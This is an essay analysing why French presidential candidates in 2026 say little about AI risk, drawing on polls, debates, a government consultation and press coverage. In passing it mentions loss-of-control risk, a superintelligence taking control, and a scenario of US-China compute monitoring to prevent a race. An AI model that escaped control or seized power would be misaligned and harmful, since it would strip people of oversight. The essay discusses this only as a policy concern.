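### No party has made AI risk its own

Parties usually campaign on issues that unite their own voters and set them apart from everyone else's. A political barometer for the newspaper La Tribune Dimanche includes examples of such issues. Ipsos bva (2026) surveyed a quota sample of 1,001 adults online from 15 to 17 July 2026 and asked which three of 12 issues concerned them most personally. The table gives the results for six of these, by the party respondents felt close to.

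| Issue | All | France insoumise | Greens | Socialists | Macron's camp | Republicans and UDI | National Rally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing power | 47% | 51% | 38% | 51% | 39% | 26% | 56% |
| Crime | 34% | 14% | 15% | 28% | 31% | 57% | 49% |
| Environment | 32% | 36% | 67% | 47% | 36% | 15% | 18% |
| Debt and deficits | 28% | 15% | 16% | 27% | 40% | 40% | 30% |
| Immigration | 27% | 3% | 7% | 11% | 11% | 42% | 59% |
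| Social inequality | 19% | 46% | 26% | 21% | 16% | 12% | 5% |

Immigration divides the parties' supporters most clearly. Most National Rally supporters put it among their top three concerns, while hardly any La France insoumise supporters did. Concern about the environment similarly sets Green supporters apart. The groups of party supporters are small, but differences of 50 points are far too large to be due to chance.

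Support for a pause in AI development is spread much more evenly, with only about seven points between the left and the far right in the Public First poll, although one poll measured what people cared about and the other what they wanted. Any party leader who promised a pause would please only about half of the party's own voters, and about half of each main rival's, which makes the issue unattractive to campaign on.

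Sovereignty is much easier for candidates to promise. *Quelle IA souveraine veulent les candidats à la présidentielle ?* (Loupia, 2026) reports that all five candidates in Paris wanted France to adopt AI with "sovereign" solutions, but disagreed about taxing AI and about European digital rules. Euronews' *What AI policy for France's next president?* (2026) also describes broad agreement that France must prepare for economic and social upheaval, and disagreement over how to achieve sovereignty.

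The word "sovereignty" hides some of the disagreement. Regards points out that everybody in Marseille used it, but that it can mean either hosting the American giants in France or getting rid of them. A candidate can therefore promise sovereignty without saying which foreign companies would lose business.

The public also wants sovereignty. The Brussels Times' *Deepfakes, sovereignty and generative tools* (2026) reports a Eurobarometer survey in which 82% of people in the EU wanted to depend less on technology from outside it, and 74% wanted support for European companies to develop AI tools that Europeans own and control. Fifty-eight percent said they would switch to a European digital provider even if it cost slightly more. These are EU-wide averages, but there is little reason to think the French are less keen, since more than three-quarters of them wanted sensitive public data kept on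 servers in Europe.

Promising sovereign AI lets politicians respond to worry about AI without slowing it down. A French model would reduce the country's dependence on the United States and might protect personal data better. It would not reduce the risk of losing control, because a system that people cannot stop is equally dangerous whoever owns it. In the same Eurobarometer survey, 80% wanted AI to be carefully regulated for safety even if developers faced some constraints, and only 15% wanted as few restrictions as possible. Europeans want both sovereignty and safety, but the candidates compete mainly on sovereignty.

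The best evidence against this explanation is that the left has started to claim regulation as its own issue. Regards reported one clear division in Marseille, between a left asking for more rules and a right that wanted to let entrepreneurs work. Left-wing voters are also the most favourable to a pause, so a left-wing candidate would lose the least support by proposing one.

Mélenchon had not gone that far by September. He usually promises a break with the existing order, but on AI he proposed to "supervise and regulate" the industry. Hadjadji (2026), in *Mélenchon et l'IA*, asks whether that falls short of his ambitions. Her article came out the same day as Amodei's call, so Mélenchon was not responding to that call.

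The essayist Laurent Alexandre, co-author of a book on AI and the 2027 election, gives a related explanation in an interview, *Les politiques sont perdus face à l'IA*. He thinks many politicians do not use AI and repeat their advisers' notes, while others understand it but avoid the subject because it frightens people and has no simple answer. This would help explain why no party has claimed the issue, since candidates who raise a frightening problem have to offer a solution. But this is one commentator's impression, and he has a book to promote that calls 2027 the last-chance election.

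### AI as a tool and as a source of fakes

The candidates in Paris mostly discussed AI as part of existing arguments, above all about the number of civil servants. According to LCP, Retailleau called AI "the remedy for bureaucracy" and said it could save almost 300,000 public jobs. He would move half of them to front-line work and leave the other half unfilled as people retired. Philippe also wanted to cut staff somewhat. Le Pen said AI should make civil servants more productive, not give the state a reason to dismiss them. In Marseille, the far-right politician Sarah Knafo had suggested cutting 800,000 posts.

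Glucksmann complained that the Paris debate was about "obsessions from before AI". He wanted to use the time saved by AI to give the French a better public service. But his own proposal to make AI and robots help fund the welfare state was also old, since the Socialist Benoît Hamon had campaigned for a robot tax in 2017.

Participants in a debate of this kind treat AI as a tool and argue about who should benefit from it. Loss of control does not fit easily into such a debate, because it concerns whether anybody can direct the tool at all. A candidate who promises to replace 150,000 civil servants with AI also has a reason not to dwell on whether AI is safe.

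AI has also come up in the campaign as a threat to the election itself. In July, Ifop's *Présidentielle 2027* (2026), the survey for Le Laboratoire de la République, found that 86% of the French feared that fake videos or recordings could influence the result. Respondents gave mostly negative answers to an open question about the use of AI in the campaign. About 35% mentioned fear, rejection or a loss of trust, 18% false information, and 15% manipulation or interference. Only about 3% mentioned regulation, transparency or responsible use, and about 5% AI's effects on society beyond the campaign.

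Ifop asked only about AI in the campaign, so these low figures show how the subject reaches people during an election, not whether voters are interested in AI policy. Fakes are also a safe subject for politicians, since every party can condemn them and France already has a law against false information during campaigns.

Other studies look at AI as an adviser to voters. *IA et politique* (Craplet, Lapointe and Zulfikarpasic, 2026) reports an Ipsos bva survey of 1,000 adults, conducted on 10–12 December 2025 and published by the Fondation Jean-Jaurès, a think tank close to the Socialists. A quarter of respondents had already asked an AI model about a politician or party, and 28% planned to use one to learn about the 2027 candidates' programmes and help them choose. RTL's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gémini ou encore Perplexity* (2026) covers a study of seven AI models' answers about the presidential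 race.

Young people seem to accept using AI to inform themselves, but not politicians using it to write for them. In the Ipsos bva survey, 65% of those aged 18 to 24 intended to consult AI about the presidential election. In Ifop's survey, 65% of the same age group said they would be less inclined to vote for a candidate who admitted using AI in the campaign.

This explanation matches both the debates and the polls, so it is almost as well supported as the explanation that no party owns the issue. But it mainly describes how people talked about AI in the campaign. It does not fully explain why candidates kept to the familiar arguments after September, when the heads of the leading laboratories had given them a new one.

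### A worry that the barometer does not list

The simplest explanation is that voters, even if they worry about AI, care more about prices, health care and crime, so candidates have little reason to talk about extinction. The Ipsos bva barometer appears to support this. In its survey of 1,000 adults on 5 and 6 May 2026, the leading issues were purchasing power, chosen by 49%, and the future of the social system, chosen by 41%. Both led again in July, with 47% and 39%.

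However, the barometer does not measure how AI ranks among the public's concerns, because AI is not one of the 12 issues listed: purchasing power, the social system, crime, the environment, debt, immigration, international crises, inequality, schools, terrorism, unemployment and epidemics.

Most respondents also used all three of their choices. The July percentages add up to 286, so people picked 2.9 issues on average. Adding AI to Ipsos bva's list would be a demanding and useful test, because AI would have to take its support mainly from other issues.

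Only 8% chose unemployment in July, although most French respondents had told IE University the previous autumn that they saw AI mainly as a threat to jobs and income. If many people expected AI to put them out of work soon, unemployment should have ranked higher. But someone with that fear could also have chosen purchasing power or the future of the social system, which depends on wage contributions.

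The wording of the Ipsos bva question probably also led fewer people to name AI. It asked what concerned them "personally", and in Truchot's survey the French were much more afraid of AI's effect on the world than of its effect on themselves and their families. More people might name AI if asked about the country's problems.

Salience can also change quickly. Between June and July 2026, the share who chose the environment rose from 20% to 32%. Worry about AI could have risen as sharply after Amodei's call, and the barometer would not have recorded it. Parties follow such rankings closely, but an issue left off the list never appears in the results, which gives pollsters little reason to add it. CESI, the engineering school the barometer is named after, has already had Ipsos ask about the risks of generative AI, so it would not be unusual to request an item on AI.

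Surveys elsewhere differ on how much importance people give AI. In Jain's figures, few American voters put it among their most important issues, but in Zhang and Johnson's 15-country poll it ranked above immigration among people's concerns for the next five years. The time frame may explain much of the difference, because people can expect AI to become a serious problem by 2031 and still vote based on this year's prices.

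Even if AI ranked last among voters' concerns, that would explain why candidates rarely mention extreme risks, but not why the government has done little about them. Governments routinely prepare for disasters that hardly anyone votes on. Only 3% of respondents chose epidemics in July, fewer than chose any other issue on the list, yet governments still stockpile vaccines and monitor new viruses.

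How much the public cares about AI risk compared with other issues may be the most important factor, but it ranks third for now because the most relevant French poll had no questions about AI.

### What the official consultation heard

The government also learns about public opinion from its own consultations, which attract particular kinds of people. CIANum, its advisory council, ran one from 9 December 2025 to 12 January 2026 to help set its priorities for the year. The Direction interministérielle de la transformation publique, the department in charge of reforming public services, published the summary, *Conseil de l’intelligence artificielle et du numérique* (2026).

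The consultation's 6,122 participants were volunteers and were not representative of the French population. Managers made up 45% of them, while manual workers, one of the most worried groups in Cluster17's 2023 poll, made up 0.4%. Half of the participants still associated digital technology and AI with anxiety, although more (60%) chose curiosity.

When asked what principles should guide digital technology, 87% of participants chose respect for privacy and personal data. When asked which three economic subjects CIANum should study first, 61% chose dependence on non-European companies. Among social subjects, the most common choices were the reliability of information (64%) and the environmental impact of digital technology and AI (45%).

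Participants in the consultation cared more about the environment than the general public seems to. The environment came near the bottom of the list of risks in the Ipsos poll for CESI. The two questions were different, but an official who relied on the consultation would probably overestimate public concern about the environment.

The same official could easily overlook extreme risks. The set answers did not include loss of control, AI-assisted weapons or human extinction. Participants could raise these subjects only by writing their own answers, and a few wrote that AI threatened the survival of humanity. Of the 602 who added their own idea of what the state should do, about a quarter wanted strict limits on digital technology and AI, and some called for a moratorium on generative AI.

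One woman from Haute-Garonne, in the south-west, wanted an independent safety body that would assess models and "ban the deployment of dangerous models". Her proposal is more specific than any Regards reported from the politicians in Marseille, and it would give the state the power that INESIA lacks.

But only about 2% of participants wanted strict limits, and even fewer wanted a moratorium. The department also used an AI assistant to sort the written answers into themes, with a human check. That is a reasonable way to handle thousands of comments, but a rare concern can get lost in a broad category such as "societal, democratic and ethical risks".

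The consultation probably strengthened priorities that officials already had. Over half of participants wanted the state to support French and European technology companies, which is government policy. CIANum later wrote about Europe's dependence on American AI. However, 54% wanted tougher penalties for companies that break French and European rules, and only 3% wanted to let companies regulate themselves. Participants repeatedly asked for a wider public debate, and one man suggested a citizens' convention on AI like the one France held on the climate.

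The consultation probably had little influence on the campaign. Presidential candidates do not depend on CIANum for ideas, and the consultation closed eight months before the September warnings. It better explains why ministers could think they had listened to the public than why their opponents did not challenge them.

### Recent campaign groups

To draw political attention, an issue usually needs organisations that brief journalists, draft amendments and press candidates for commitments. The French groups that do this for extreme AI risks are young. CeSIA dates from 2024, and Pause IA is the French branch of PauseAI, a movement that began in the Netherlands in 2023. Both have far fewer members than the big environmental organisations or trade unions.

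Larger groups have campaigned on AI, but mostly about other dangers. In June 2026, as the EU was weakening parts of the AI Act, a coalition that included Greenpeace International and European Digital Rights protested outside the European Commission. They were protesting against the influence of big technology companies, according to The Brussels Times. Ava Lee of People vs Big Tech accused the EU of declaring digital sovereignty while tearing up its legal foundations. Even these campaigners for stricter rules argued partly in terms of sovereignty.

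In September, Amodei, Altman, Musk and Hassabis, who reach far more people than any French association, all called for a slower pace. French candidates talked more about AI afterwards but did not make a slowdown a major theme, which suggests that a lack of powerful messengers was not the main problem. A larger CeSIA might still have made a difference, because it could have asked each candidate a precise question about French policy, which no American executive did.

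Advocacy groups grow when many people care enough about an issue to join or donate, so their small size may be a result of the public giving AI risk low priority as much as a cause of politicians' silence about it.

### Rules made in Brussels

A French president cannot rewrite the AI Act alone. The European Parliament approved the changes to it in June, and the European Commission enforces the rules for the most powerful models. A candidate might reasonably avoid promising something that depends on 26 other governments. Critics of AI policy also have good reason to take their complaints to Brussels, as the June protesters did. A Commission spokesperson replied to such criticism that the new package combined simpler rules with stronger protection, including a ban on AI tools that undress people in photographs.

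Yet Loupia and Euronews both list Europe among the subjects that divided the candidates in December. The EU also limits what a president can do about deficits and immigration, and more than a quarter of the French named each among their top three concerns in July. The EU's powers have not kept these issues out of the campaign, and it is hard to see why they would keep AI out.

The EU's role in regulating AI may explain why candidates propose few new AI laws, but it does not explain why they say little about treaties, the measures that matter most for extreme risks. CeSIA wants international agreements on the most dangerous uses of AI. French presidents traditionally lead foreign policy, so a presidential campaign is the obvious time to ask candidates how they would use that power.

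### Whether the press treats the danger as hype

French intellectuals often see talk of extinction as advertising. The journalist Rémi Noyon explains in his newsletter (*Une pause IA entre quoi et quoi ?*, 2026) that sceptics find terms such as "artificial general intelligence" vague. They also think that talk of the end of the world distracts from real problems, such as a financial bubble, the loss of skilled work, the concentration of wealth, data centres' carbon emissions and the military use of AI. He cites the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, which argues that claims of imminent general intelligence keep investors putting money in. The warnings were also growing more urgent as AI companies prepared to list on the stock market.

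Noyon shares much of this scepticism, but he published the essay on 15 September because he had begun to doubt it. While joking with colleagues about the odds of everyone dying before 2030, he wondered whether they were being short-sighted. He compares them to the geologists who were slow to accept climate change because they were used to thinking about immense natural forces and very long cycles, and found it hard to believe that people could alter the atmosphere. He thinks his own amusement when American developers say they are creating a god in a box could be a similar mistake.

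His main objection to the warnings is that their examples and their conclusion involve different dangers. The examples are usually existing dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks and engineered viruses, where AI gives some people more power over others. The conclusion is that a superintelligence will take control of everyone.

The distinction between misuse and loss of control makes the politicians' silence harder to justify. A candidate can think a machine takeover is absurd and still want controls on models that help criminals make biological weapons. In CeSIA's survey, at least as many people worried about such weapons as about loss of control.

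Noyon is less impressed by proposals for a pause. He looks at a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. The two countries monitor each other's computing power, temporarily stop training new models, and build new data centres within range of each other's missiles to deter cheating. Noyon finds this funny, especially the location of the data centres. Readers who share his reaction may take the danger seriously and still see no realistic policy to vote for.

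One essay cannot show how common scepticism is among French journalists, and several news outlets covered the warnings seriously. On 4 September, a week before translating Amodei, Puel published a long article in Le Grand Continent on the American senator's demand for a pause, *Bernie Sanders : « Nous devons mettre l’IA en pause. IMMÉDIATEMENT »* (2026). Euronews put the fear of AI going astray in the headline of *Les géants de l'IA appellent à freiner par crainte d'une dérive* (2026) and included "end of the world" among the article's tags. The same day, RTL's *Nous devançons la Chine* (2026) reported that the debate about AI had flared up over the past week and that Trump had called the people raising the alarm "negative forces".

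Press scepticism is therefore the least convincing of the seven explanations. Anyone who followed French news in September could have learned that the heads of the leading AI companies wanted to slow down, and why. Eleven days after the Euronews and RTL articles, politicians debated AI in Marseille. According to Regards, the debate was largely about national sovereignty.
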